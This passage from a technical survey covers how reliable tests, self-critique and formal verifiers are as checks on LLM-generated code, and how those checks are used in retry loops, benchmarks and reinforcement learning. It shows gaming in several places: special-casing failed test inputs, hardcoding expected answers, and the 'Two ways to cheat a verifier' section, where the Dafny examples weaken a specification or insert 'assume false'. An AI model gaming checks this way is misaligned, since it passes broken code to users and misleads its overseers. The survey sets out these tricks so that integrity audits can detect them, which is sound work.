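Feedback can make acceptance more reliable. If an error message shows the model where its mistake is, *p* rises on the next attempt. If *p* rose from 1% to 10% while *f* stayed at 5%, the share of accepted code that is correct would rise from 17% to 69%.

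Feedback can also make acceptance less reliable, because it reveals what the validator checks. A failed test may show an input and its expected output, and the model can then add a special case for that input without fixing the underlying mistake. Such revisions raise *f*, because more wrong programs pass the tests. If *f* rose to 20% while *p* stayed at 1%, only about 5% of accepted programs would be right.

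Even without feedback, attempts may be less varied than the formula assumes. A model that misreads a task may produce nearly the same wrong program every time. Iyengar notes that his formula does not cover such near-duplicates, which may bias it, especially over many attempts.

### Resampling against unit tests

In *Inference Scaling fLaws*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested whether a weak model could match a strong one by generating solutions until one passed unit tests. They used two collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each collection's original tests served as the validator, and accepted code counted as correct only if it also passed a much larger extended test suite. Each model produced at least 50 solutions per task.

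The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted code that failed the extended tests. In many cases, a weak model's accepted code was correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by a stronger model. In those cases, retrying could not close the gap, because it does not make accepted code more likely to be correct. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the accepted code was wrong.

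Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worthwhile if wrong code does harm. They took 200 solutions per HumanEval task and gave a loop one point for ending with a right program, no points for ending with nothing, and a penalty for ending with a wrong program. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero. These results ignore the cost of computation, so the limits come entirely from the harm done by wrong code.

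If a correct program earns one point and an incorrect one loses *c* points, accepting a program has positive expected value only when its probability of being correct exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 80% for a penalty of four. Later acceptances come increasingly from hard problems, so their probability of being correct eventually drops below that level.

Stroebl and colleagues quantify this decline with a simple model whose values they set from Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, and the language model solves them correctly 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it solves them correctly 13% of the time. The tests accept all correct programs and 25% of wrong ones. A program that passes on the first attempt is therefore correct about 84% of the time. One rejection raises the probability that the task is hard from 42% to 83%, so a program that passes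 on the second attempt is correct only 58% of the time, and one that passes on the third, 42%. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the break-even point is 50%, and the loop should stop after two attempts.

The exact limits apply to models from 2024 and earlier and to small tasks with particular tests, and would change with a stronger model or a better test suite. Even among the models tested, some showed a steep rise in the share of accepted code that was wrong as attempts increased, while others showed only a slow rise. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

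### Later evidence on the ceiling

Iyengar reanalysed the same data and measured *f* itself, the share of wrong code that passes. Across 17 models on HumanEval, *f* rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding that stronger models' accepted code is right more often, because *f* is a share of wrong code, while that finding is about a share of accepted code. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and has an *f* of 1.5%, while a strong one is right 85% of the time and has an *f* of 31%. Accepted code is then right about 88% of the time for the weak model and 95% for the strong one, because the strong model makes far fewer mistakes.

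So *f* depends on which wrong programs the model tends to write as well as on the test suite, and a rate measured with last year's model may understate the rate for this year's.

The tests matter just as much. Iyengar also ran 80,403 programs for CodeContests problems against each problem's public tests and then against its full set. On most problems no wrong programs passed the public tests, but on a few many did. Retrying therefore kept helping for longer than in Bae's simulation. As the budget per problem grew from the equivalent of 4 small-model attempts to the equivalent of 256, the estimated share of problems that ended with a correct program rose from 2.9% to 15.3%. This measure does not penalise wrong programs, whereas Stroebl and colleagues' experiment did, and that penalty made retrying harmful.

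Iyengar also proves a bound that shows when the ceiling can be ignored. Over *N* attempts, false acceptances lower the share of problems solved by at most *N* times the average *f*. With an average *f* of 0.1% and ten attempts, the loss is at most one percentage point.

Dorner and colleagues (2026) prove in *ROC-N-Reroll* that the accuracy of these methods on each problem depends on the validator's ROC curve, which plots the share of correct outputs it accepts against the share of incorrect outputs it accepts as its threshold changes. They conclude that performance with many attempts generally cannot be predicted from performance with few. Their experiments used mathematics problems, but the proof is not specific to mathematics.

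Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and left model-written tests as an open question. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) evaluates model-written tests on four coding benchmarks, with 500 attempts per task. For many tasks, at least one attempt was correct, but the tests could not distinguish it from incorrect ones. Even with the best possible selection based on test results, the share of tasks solved was 5.4 to 18.6 percentage points below the share with a correct candidate. The gap was largest on BigCodeBench, where correct and incorrect programs often behaved identically on every generated test. Better tests could close this gap, but a better way of choosing among the candidates could not.

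### What random tests can certify

The calculations so far require an estimate of *f*. Random testing gives a guarantee without one, but only about how often the program fails, and a program that fails rarely is still wrong. Suppose a tester draws inputs at random, independently of the program, and knows the right output for each. If the program fails on at least 1% of such inputs, it passes any one test with probability at most 0.99, and 300 in a row with probability at most 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. After 300 passes and no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The number of tests needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate to be excluded, so getting below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

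The guarantee covers only the distribution that the test inputs came from. If the tester fills short arrays with random integers from a range of a billion, duplicates almost never occur, and the version of Find that returns the last match instead of the first will pass all 300 tests. But it will often return the wrong position if the user's arrays hold exam grades from 1 to 5.

More tests also cannot reveal a fault in behavior that none of them measures. For example, tests that compare only outputs cannot reveal the timing leak in the password check. *Skeleton Coding* (2026) considers all the programs that the tests cannot distinguish from a reference program. If only 80% of these programs, weighted by their probability before testing, are acceptable to the user, no finite test suite can raise the probability of correctness above 80%.

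The 300-test guarantee doesn't hold if the model has revised its code against those same tests. The calculation assumes the program was fixed before the tester drew the inputs, but the revised program depends partly on those inputs. In the extreme case, the model could write a program that stores the 300 expected answers in a table and returns nonsense for every other input. That program would pass every test despite having a failure rate close to 100%.

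Choosing among many candidates weakens the guarantee even without such cheating. If 100 programs each fail on 1% of inputs, about five of them should pass all 300 tests by luck, and a loop that stops at the first pass will probably return one of those. When the model learns only that each candidate was rejected, its next attempt doesn't depend on which inputs the tester drew, so the tester can compensate with a larger suite. For a limit of 100 attempts, about 760 tests restore the 95% guarantee, because any given bad program then has less than a 0.05% chance of passing.

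Detailed feedback removes that protection because each revision can depend on which tests failed. The tester then has to count every program the model might have written in response to different tests, and there may be an enormous number of them. A simple remedy is to draw 300 new inputs after the last revision and use them once. If the program fails and the model revises it again, those inputs are no longer new. Hidden tests work on the same principle, and they too lose their value if their results keep going back to the model.

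### A sound verifier and the user's intent

For a sound formal verifier, *f* is zero for the stated property. The formula then gives 100% for any *p*, provided the verifier accepts some correct code, and retrying does not lower that figure. Stroebl and colleagues accordingly treat proof checkers as validators with no false acceptances. A low *t* only slows the loop, because more attempts are needed.

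That time can still be considerable. *Skeleton Coding* analyses a program made of separate parts, each with its own exact check. If five parts each have an independent 50% chance of being right, a model that rewrites the whole program every time needs 32 attempts on average. If it retries each part separately, it needs an average of two attempts per part, or ten in all.

However, the user usually cares about more than the stated property. Measured against the user's intent, *f* is the share of unwanted programs that the verifier accepts because they satisfy the specification. If the specification lacks the "no earlier match" postcondition, for example, these programs include the version of Find that always reports *x* as absent. If *f* is 5%, the earlier figures of 90% and 17% for tested code also apply to formally verified code.

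With a weak specification, false rejections again affect how likely accepted code is to be right. The always-absent version needs no invariant, so Dafny can accept it immediately, while a right version of Find may fail because it lacks one. With *p* = 30% and *f* = 5%, suppose the verifier accepts only 20% of right programs because the rest lack a complete proof. Accepted code is then right 63% of the time instead of 90%. Better proof search can therefore make accepted programs more likely to be what the user wanted, because the verifier accepts more of the right ones.

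The verifier's own record cannot show how large this *f* is. Estimating it requires an independent account of what the user wanted, such as tests written from the original request or a person's reading of the specification.

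## Experiments comparing self-critique with external validators

The probability formula for accepted code also applies when the judge is a language model, but using it requires knowing how often the model accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. Experiments can measure the value of the model's judgments by running the same loop twice, once with the model judging its own answers and once with a sound validator judging them. The same model writes the answers both times, so a difference in the results comes from the judge.

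### GPT-4 on puzzles with exact checks

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) compared self-critique by OpenAI's GPT-4 with external validators. Many researchers had expected self-critique to work because checking an answer often takes less computation than finding one, but Stechly and colleagues doubted that this argument applies to language models. If a model mostly retrieves approximate matches from its training data, the computational difficulty of a task is a poor guide to how well the model will do it.

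The experiments used puzzles for which a short program can check any answer exactly. In Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 1, 1, 4 and 6, for example, it could multiply them. In graph colouring, it assigns one of a fixed number of colours to each point in a network so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it plans moves that rearrange blocks into a goal position. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the names disguised.

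The model had up to 15 rounds on each of 100 problems per puzzle, and each prompt included all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. If the judge never accepted an answer, the model's last answer counted. Stechly and colleagues also varied how much detail the validator's feedback contained. In some runs, they gave no feedback and resent the original prompt until the validator accepted an answer.

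| Condition | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no judge | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Most common of 15 answers, no judge | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |
| Self-critique | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Validator, pass or fail only | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Validator, first error reported | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Validator, all errors reported | not run | 34% | 83% | 6% |
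| Validator, up to 15 fresh attempts | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| Validator, up to 25 fresh attempts | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |

The validator raised accuracy on all four puzzles. Self-critique raised it only on Blocksworld, and by less than the validator did. On the other three, self-critique lowered accuracy, from 16% to 2% on graph colouring but by only two and four problems out of 100 on the remaining two.

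Extra attempts alone do not explain the validator's advantage, because taking the most common of 15 answers, without a judge, gave almost the same accuracy as a single attempt.

### Why self-critique lowered accuracy

To find out why, Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 solely as a judge, mostly on answers they had constructed to be correct or to contain known errors. They then repeated the test with a prompt that asked GPT-4 to reason step by step before deciding.

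| Puzzle | False acceptances | False rejections | False acceptances, step by step | False rejections, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 0.2% | 4.3% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | 10.7% | 60.2% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 7.6% | 23.9% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | 3.2% | 72.8% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct answers, so the loop discarded almost every correct answer it found and usually ended on a wrong one. False rejections did little harm in Bae's simulation of retries, but the judge there rejected only 20% of correct answers, and the loop could soon produce another correct one. A judge that rejects 96% of correct answers will probably use up all 15 rounds.

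GPT-4 judged 72.4% of the colourings correctly, but 382 of the 500 were wrong, so a program that rejected everything would have scored 76.4%. GPT-4 also accepted a smaller share of right colourings (4.2%) than of wrong ones (6.5%), so on this set its acceptance was slight evidence that a colouring was wrong.

GPT-4's written criticism was also often false, and the loop passed it on to the next attempt. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 rejected an answer for the numbers 2, 5, 8 and 11 and offered (11 − 2) × 5 + 8 as the correct one, which equals 53, not 24. In graph colouring, it typically picked two vertices of the same colour and wrongly claimed that an edge connected them.

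GPT-4 was worse at judging its own mistakes than artificial ones. In Game of 24, it correctly judged 95.5% of random expressions and 92.1% of expressions in which the researchers had changed one operation, but only 71% of those it had written itself. The error rates in the table come mostly from constructed answers, so they may understate how often GPT-4 misjudges answers in a self-critique loop.

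Part of the failure came from how Stechly and colleagues asked the model to judge answers. When they had it judge step by step, the self-critique loop's accuracy on Game of 24 rose from 3% to 32%, close to the 38% reached with the validator, but the judge produced 17 times as much text. The same change did little elsewhere, with accuracy moving from 2% to 0% in graph colouring, from 55% to 53% in Blocksworld and from 0% to 5% in Mystery Blocksworld. These results matter for later models because many now reason at length by default.

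### Retrying without feedback

A validator gives a verdict and, in most loops, an explanation. Stechly and colleagues found that the verdict accounted for most of the improvement. Fifteen fresh attempts at graph colouring, with no feedback and no memory of earlier attempts, gave 40% accuracy, slightly more than any version with feedback. Fresh attempts also use fewer tokens, because the prompt does not grow with each round. With 150 fresh attempts, accuracy on Game of 24 reached 70%. Tree of Thoughts, a search method in which the model evaluates partial solutions, had a reported accuracy of 74% at a similar cost.

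Blocksworld is an exception that the paper's summary omits. Accuracy was 60% when the validator reported only that a plan had failed, 87% when it also identified the first mistake, and 68% with fresh attempts. The experiment did not test why Blocksworld differs, but feedback on which move is impossible, and why, may help the model repair the rest of a plan. In graph colouring, changing one point to fix a reported clash can easily create another.

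### The LLM-Modulo proposal

Stechly and colleagues conclude that a language model should generate ideas inside a system that has external checks. Their proposal fits the LLM-Modulo framework, which Kambhampati and other colleagues proposed earlier. In this framework, the model proposes solutions and a sound validator judges them. If no single validator covers the whole task, several partial critics each check the criteria they have access to, and a solution counts as verified only when all of them accept it.

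For generated code, the critics could be a compiler, a test suite and a formal verifier. Even if all three are sound, code that passes them is guaranteed to have only the properties they check, which may not include everything the user wanted.

That problem does not arise in the puzzles, because the validator's rule is the whole task. An expression that uses the four numbers and equals 24 is correct by definition. This lets the experiment isolate the judge's contribution, but it leaves out cases where self-critique might do better than a validator. For example, a model that reads the user's request could notice a postcondition missing from the specification, while a formal verifier would not.

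### The generation–verification gap

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the puzzle results depend on one model. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, defined a measure for comparing many models as judges. The generation–verification gap is the accuracy of a generator's answers after a judge has filtered them, minus their accuracy before:

gap = accuracy of accepted answers − accuracy of all answers.

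The paper's example is a question about how much a babysitter earns in 50 minutes at $12 an hour. A model gives five answers, three of them right, so its accuracy is 60%. The judge accepts two right answers and one wrong one, so accuracy among the accepted answers is 66.7%, a gap of 6.7 percentage points over the model's overall accuracy.

In the earlier notation, the gap for a single problem is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*) − *p*. It is positive whenever the judge accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. GPT-4's error rates in graph colouring would give a negative gap, so filtering would leave a smaller proportion of right answers than no filtering.

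A generator that is 99% accurate can gain at most one point, however good the judge is. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each problem by the largest improvement possible. In the babysitting example, a gain of 6.7 points out of a possible 40 is a relative gap of about 17%.

They measured these gaps in Qwen, Llama and Yi base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers per problem and judged each answer once. On school mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from judging their own answers. With some judging prompts, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute.

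The type of task mattered too. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point even for a model that answered 41% of them correctly, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact cannot check it either. On small Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model from about 9% to 26% but did not help the three smaller Qwen-2 models. Checking a Sudoku is computationally much easier than solving one, but the smaller models still could not check them reliably.

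Results also changed when a different model judged the same generator's answers. On the mathematics problems, the largest Qwen-2 model improved the smallest one's answers by up to 25 points but its own by only about 2. The smallest model made the largest one's answers worse. A strong model's remaining mistakes are evidently harder to detect, so the benefit of self-verification does not simply grow as models improve.

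### Reasoning models as judges

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) extended this comparison to models trained to reason at length. The study tested 37 openly available models on nine benchmarks of logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Each model judged its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from models in different families.

Their measure, verifier gain, is also the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. But they calculate it over a whole benchmark after one judgement per answer. Retries would bring in more of the hard problems, where accepted answers are less reliable, so the gain can overstate what a retry loop achieves. Lu and colleagues ran such a loop for 144 pairs of generator and judge, with up to ten attempts per problem. Pairs with a higher gain improved more, so the measure is useful for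 comparing judges even if it doesn't predict the exact improvement.

Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers, somewhat larger when they judged a sibling model's answers, and largest when they judged answers from another model family. Models that were better at solving the problems were no better at improving their own answers. They were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they or a sibling had written it.

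Similarity between the models seems to explain part of this. Lu and colleagues measured how similar the written solutions of each pair of models were, and found that the judge accepted wrong answers more often when the solutions were more similar. This matches the earlier point that a second validator helps only if its errors differ from the first's.

Training the Qwen3 models in reasoning raised their accuracy by 35 percentage points on average and made them better at judging answers from other model families. But they also accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-verification.

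Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves little for a separate check to find. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Such phrases do not prove that a model checked anything. But if the models do check as they work, that would explain the false acceptances, because the mistakes left in a solution would be the ones the model cannot recognise.

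The GPT-4 result therefore holds only in part. GPT-4 failed mainly by rejecting right answers, and Lu and colleagues found that false rejections become rarer as judge models get larger. Self-verification mostly failed to help the strongest models in their study, which is a milder result than the collapse in graph colouring. The remaining problem is false acceptance, which a loop cannot recover from.

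These experiments did not include code, and the largest model had 72 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues also limited each answer to 8,192 tokens and discarded any that lacked a final verdict or solution, which may have removed some of the longest chains of reasoning.

### Detailed feedback on loop invariants

In self-repair, a model revises its own faulty program. Lu and colleagues list an early study of self-repair, *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* by Olausson and colleagues (2023), among the sceptical work on self-improvement. It is still unclear how much a formal verifier's explanations help in a self-repair loop.

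Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, studied this with loop invariants for C programs. In one of their examples, rewritten here in Dafny's style, *a* goes up or down by one on each pass, and the task is to prove that it ends between −*m* and *m*, where *m* is positive:

```
a := 0;
j := 1;
while j <= m {
  if Unknown() { a := a + 1; } else { a := a - 1; }
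  j := j + 1;
}
assert -m <= a <= m;
```

The model proposed that *a* always lies between −(*j* − 1) and *j* − 1, and that *j* is at least 1. Both statements are true, but they do not prove the assertion. When the loop ends, the verifier can prove only that *j* is greater than *m*. It cannot rule out *j* = *m* + 5, which would allow *a* to be as large as *m* + 4.

When the researchers told the model only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, it replaced the useful invariant with the assertion itself, that *a* lies between −*m* and *m*. The verifier cannot prove that each pass through the loop preserves it, because a pass that starts with *a* equal to *m* may end with *a* equal to *m* + 1.

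Their tool, LORIS, instead prompts the model to write a proof of the step that failed. A second session of the same model translates each line of the proof into a logical implication, which the solver Z3 checks. In this case, the written proof relied on *j* being equal to *m* + 1 when the loop ends, and Z3 reported that this does not follow from *j* > *m*. LORIS returned this result to the model, which added the missing invariant, *j* ≤ *m* + 1. The proof then succeeded.

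The researchers checked 108 translated steps by hand and found 90 correct. An incorrect translation can mislead the model and waste a turn, but it cannot cause a false acceptance, because the program verifier Frama-C makes the final decision on the invariants.

On 460 C programs, LORIS with GPT-4.1 succeeded in 93.1% of runs, compared with 84.6% and 84.9% for two earlier tools. The earlier tools give the model counterexamples, specific values that break a proposed invariant. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, one of them did slightly better than LORIS, at 82.6% against 81.9%.

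The comparison doesn't isolate feedback as cleanly as the puzzle experiments did. The earlier tools also use different methods to assemble invariants from the model's suggestions, and LORIS used more tokens per success, although all three had the same limits. The main comparison also didn't include a version with pass-or-fail feedback or one with only fresh attempts. The closest substitute is the set of first answers from the five runs of each program. With GPT-4.1, these solved 305 programs at least once, and LORIS solved another 140 only after feedback. More fresh attempts might have solved some of those 140.

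The evaluation of the termination prover RAINFALL is a more direct comparison because it varied only the feedback. With detailed messages, RAINFALL proved termination for only six more programs than with a bare report of failure, but most of the programs needed no feedback, which limited how much any message could add. Together with the Blocksworld result, this suggests that detailed feedback helps when it identifies a mistake that the model can fix without disturbing the rest of its answer.

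LORIS's failures support this interpretation. In one program, a branch of the loop could never run, and a correct proof depended on that fact. The model treated the branch as reachable and kept repairing individual steps of a proof that could not work. In another program, after a proof failed, the model weakened or deleted an invariant that it needed to strengthen.

### A model judge inside a coding agent

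A coding agent takes dozens of actions before it finishes, and a judge can intervene at any of them. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, trained a small language model to score each action the agent proposes. If the score is high enough, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, it proposes alternatives, which the model also scores, and takes the highest-scoring one.

The judge's training data came from 500 successful runs by two stronger models, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At points along each run, other models suggested different next actions. These were executed to see what happened, and GPT-5.6 scored them. The judge learned to predict an action's effect and score before the agent executes it.

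They tested the judge on SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks in which an agent has to resolve a reported issue in a real software project. An agent running MiniMax-M2.7 resolved 75.5% of the tasks alone and 77.2% with the judge, which intervened on only 3.4% of actions. The cost rose by 9%, not counting the judge. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model whose actions were not used to train the judge, the share of tasks resolved rose from 72.6% to 74.3%.

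A gain of 1.7 points is about nine tasks, and the reported variation between runs is about one point in either direction. Zou and colleagues also used 202 of the same tasks to choose the score below which the judge steps in for MiniMax-M2.7, which may have inflated that model's result. They did no such tuning for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so its similar gain is better evidence. Much of the benefit did not depend on the special training. Without it, the same small model reached 76.9% with MiniMax-M2.7, although it stepped in almost four times as often.

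Self-verification at every action was expensive and had almost no benefit. When MiniMax-M2.7 chose each action from three of its own proposals, it resolved 75.3% of tasks at more than three times the cost. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained less than a tenth of a point at four times the cost. In a preliminary test, the researchers told MiniMax-M2.7 that a judge would choose among its proposals and asked it for varied alternatives. Its success rate fell to about 70%, apparently because having to produce alternatives disrupted how it usually explored and repaired the code.

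Zou and colleagues also had each agent complete every task three times and choose its best run. This resembles the puzzle experiment, but uses current models and real code. MiniMax-M2.7's choices resolved 75.9% of the tasks, while a perfect judge, which picks a successful run whenever there is one, would have resolved 82.2%. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 74.3% and 80.6%. The gaps come from tasks where the agent produced a successful solution but failed to recognise it. Self-verification achieved only about 6% of the possible improvement for MiniMax-M2.7 and 21% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

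The perfect judge in this comparison uses the benchmark's verdict on each run, which a user would not have. It also repeats any mistakes in that verdict, so a run that passes the benchmark's tests counts as a success even if the code does something the user did not want.

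## Benchmarks and training runs with a formal verifier

The puzzles that GPT-4 solved more often with an external validator had rules that captured the whole task. For code, the closest equivalent is a formal verifier that checks a program against a specification supplied with the task. A verifier that works as designed accepts no program that violates the specification. Benchmarks therefore measure how often a model writes code and proof annotations that the verifier accepts, and training runs are meant to raise that rate.

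### The vericoding benchmark

Vericoding means generating formally verified code from a formal specification. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. They come from existing verification benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries. Language models translated many of the specifications from one language to another.

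One task asks for a function that adds two binary numbers, each stored as a list of bits with the lowest bit first. In Dafny's style, it looks like this:

```
method Add(v1: seq<int>, v2: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  requires ValidBits(v1) && ValidBits(v2)
  ensures ValidBits(r)
  ensures Value(r) == Value(v1) + Value(v2)
{
  // the model writes the code and the proof annotations
}
```

The task also defines ValidBits (every element is 0 or 1) and Value (the number the bits represent). The code is schoolbook addition with a carry. The proof is harder, because the model has to state how the carry and the bits produced so far relate to the values of the two inputs.

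The model returns text for each gap, and a script inserts it into a fixed template, so the model cannot change the specification. The script also checks for known ways of bypassing the proof, such as Lean's "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof. If the script or the verifier rejects the result, the model receives the error messages and tries again. It gets five attempts in total, or ten on the hardest set, which includes the addition task.

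Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models on between 2,100 and 2,400 tasks in each language.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.2% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The paper's headline figures, in the right-hand column, show what a user could get by running all nine models on every task and keeping whatever the verifier accepts. This pooling is legitimate with a sound verifier, but it takes up to 45 attempts on most tasks and up to 90 on the hardest set, and the pooled figures are a poor measure of any one model.

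Bursuc and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences between languages. Dafny's integers have no size limit, whereas Verus checks real Rust code, so the proof must also show that no calculation overflows. Verus is also newer, so models have been trained on less of it, and the translated specifications often mix up its mathematical types with Rust's types. For Lean, they think models have been trained mainly on mathematical theorems rather than on programs. A person writing a Lean proof also sees what remains to be proved after every step, while the models were shown this only five times per task.

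The comparison between languages is not quite even, because about a quarter of the Lean tasks rely on a new Lean feature for reasoning about step-by-step programs. The nine models together solved only 7.6% of those tasks. Excluding those tasks, the Lean figure would be about 33%.

In all three languages, the models wrote implementations easily but struggled with the proofs. On one set of 157 tasks, adding a description in ordinary language did not improve success. In Dafny, for example, the share of tasks solved by at least one model went from 87.3% to 86.6%. The specification evidently contained enough information about what to write.

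### Progress on DafnyBench

DafnyBench, a collection of 782 human-written programs, has a longer record of results. In its original task, the model receives correct code and a specification and has to supply only the missing proof annotations. Claude Opus 3 had the best result in June 2024, at 68%. Bursuc and colleagues measured 89% for Claude Opus 4.1 a little over a year later. They also report 96%, but that figure again combines results from several models, so the single-model gain is from 68% to 89%.

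Writing the code as well as the proof is harder. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 67% of 443 such tasks derived from DafnyBench. Ma and colleagues later tested newer models on 124 tasks of this kind, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 92.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 97.6%. The two sets of tasks differ, and the newer models had up to 20 turns instead of five attempts, so part of the improvement may come from the extra turns. Researchers outside Anthropic made both measurements, so the results are more credible than a developer's own claims. However, many DafnyBench programs come from public GitHub code, and the models may have seen the solutions in training.

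Models have become much better at writing proofs in Dafny. However, the median DafnyBench program is only 31 lines long, and success in Dafny doesn't necessarily carry over to other verifiers.

### Verifiers that models know less well

VeriFast checks C programs that change memory through pointers. It uses separation logic, in which a specification states which memory locations a function may use and that certain locations do not overlap. This lets the verifier rule out errors such as using memory after releasing it, but it requires far more annotation. A function that adds an element to the end of a linked list has 16 lines of code and needs 34 lines of annotations, including lines like these:

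```
//@ close lseg(curr, 0);
//@ lseg_merge(head, curr, 0);
```

The first line combines facts about individual memory cells into the single fact that a well-formed list segment starts at *curr*. The second applies a lemma that joins this segment to the part of the list before it. VeriFast cannot reliably infer these steps automatically.

Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, tested how well models write VeriFast specifications for 303 C functions. They compared ten models and eight ways of prompting on a small sample, then ran the best three models on the full set. VeriFast accepted 31.4% of the results, and about 91% kept the behaviour of the original code. The researchers repaired a sample of 50 failed functions by hand and traced 94% of the errors to poor knowledge of the verifier, including its syntax and its rules for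 reasoning about memory, rather than to faulty logic in general.

The most successful model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The models did better when given formal preconditions and postconditions than when given a description in words.

*TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026) found similar errors in a much smaller test. Claude Sonnet 4 translated ten Python functions into WhyML, the language of the Why3 verification platform, with up to ten repair rounds for each. About half of its errors came from gaps in its knowledge, mostly of Why3's libraries, and about 30% from syntax. A function that sums an array took all ten rounds.

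Danial and Khan report only one failure, a bubble sort, so the tool mostly slowed the model down rather than preventing it from succeeding. The model also wrote the specifications, and they observed that it fell back on the simplest one when a postcondition was too hard. Its successes may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem.

If most failures come from unfamiliarity with a tool, practice with that tool should remove many of them. Reinforcement learning provides such practice, because the model makes many attempts and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. But training also reinforces any attempt that scores well without doing the task.

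### Two ways to cheat a verifier

One way is to change the specification. A model could delete two of the three postconditions of Find and submit this:

```
method Find(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (n: int)
  ensures 0 <= n <= a.Length
{
  n := 0;
}
```

The program passes verification but no longer finds anything. Adding a precondition can have the same effect. For instance, if the method requires an empty array, returning zero is always correct.

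The other way is to leave the specification alone and assume what the proof should establish:

```
method Find(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (n: int)
  ensures 0 <= n <= a.Length
  ensures n < a.Length ==> a[n] == x
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < n ==> a[j] != x
{
  n := 0;
  assume false;
}
```

An "assume" statement makes the verifier accept a claim without proof. Every statement follows from a false assumption, so the verifier treats all three postconditions as proved, even though the code returns zero for every array. An axiom or a lemma without a proof can have the same effect.

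Both tricks exploit what the verifier takes as given, so a sound verifier doesn't prevent either of them. Ma and colleagues therefore added an integrity audit of every submission. One part extracts each clause of the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original. The model may change the layout or the order of independent clauses, but it may not weaken, strengthen, remove or add a clause. If the task supplies the code, the audit also rejects changes to it. The other part searches for constructs that make the verifier accept a claim without proof, and rejects any that were not in the original task.

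### A score for partial proofs

Ma and colleagues trained models by comparing several attempts at the same task, eight in the case of their largest model. An attempt's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

(score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

If the score only records whether the program verified, eight failed attempts all receive zero, and the model learns nothing from them even if one was a single step from a proof. The researchers therefore score each attempt by the share of proof obligations it satisfies, which they call the obligation ratio.

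They sort obligations into five kinds: postconditions, preconditions of called methods, safety conditions such as array bounds, loop invariants, and termination. For each kind, let *N* be the number of obligations that the task requires and *e* the number of failures that the verifier reports. The share satisfied is

*r* = max(0, *N* − *e*) / *N*,

and the obligation ratio is the weighted average of *r* over the kinds that occur in the task. When the model writes the code, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety conditions 0.5, and the other two kinds 0.25. When it only adds annotations to correct code, invariants have a weight of 1, postconditions 0.5 and the rest 0.25.

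For example, a model took four attempts to write a program that decides whether a key occurs exactly once. The first attempt scored 0.33. On the second, the invariants held but the postcondition failed, so the score was (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) / 1.5, or 0.67. The third scored 1 even though it did not verify, because its only failure was an assertion that the model had added, which is not one of the task's obligations. A pass-or-fail score would have been zero for all three.

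The task fixes the obligation counts *N* before the model writes anything, so the model can't raise its ratio by giving itself easy things to prove. If its own annotations counted, a model that had satisfied one of three obligations could add ten copies of the invariant "true" and raise its ratio from 1/3 to 11/13.

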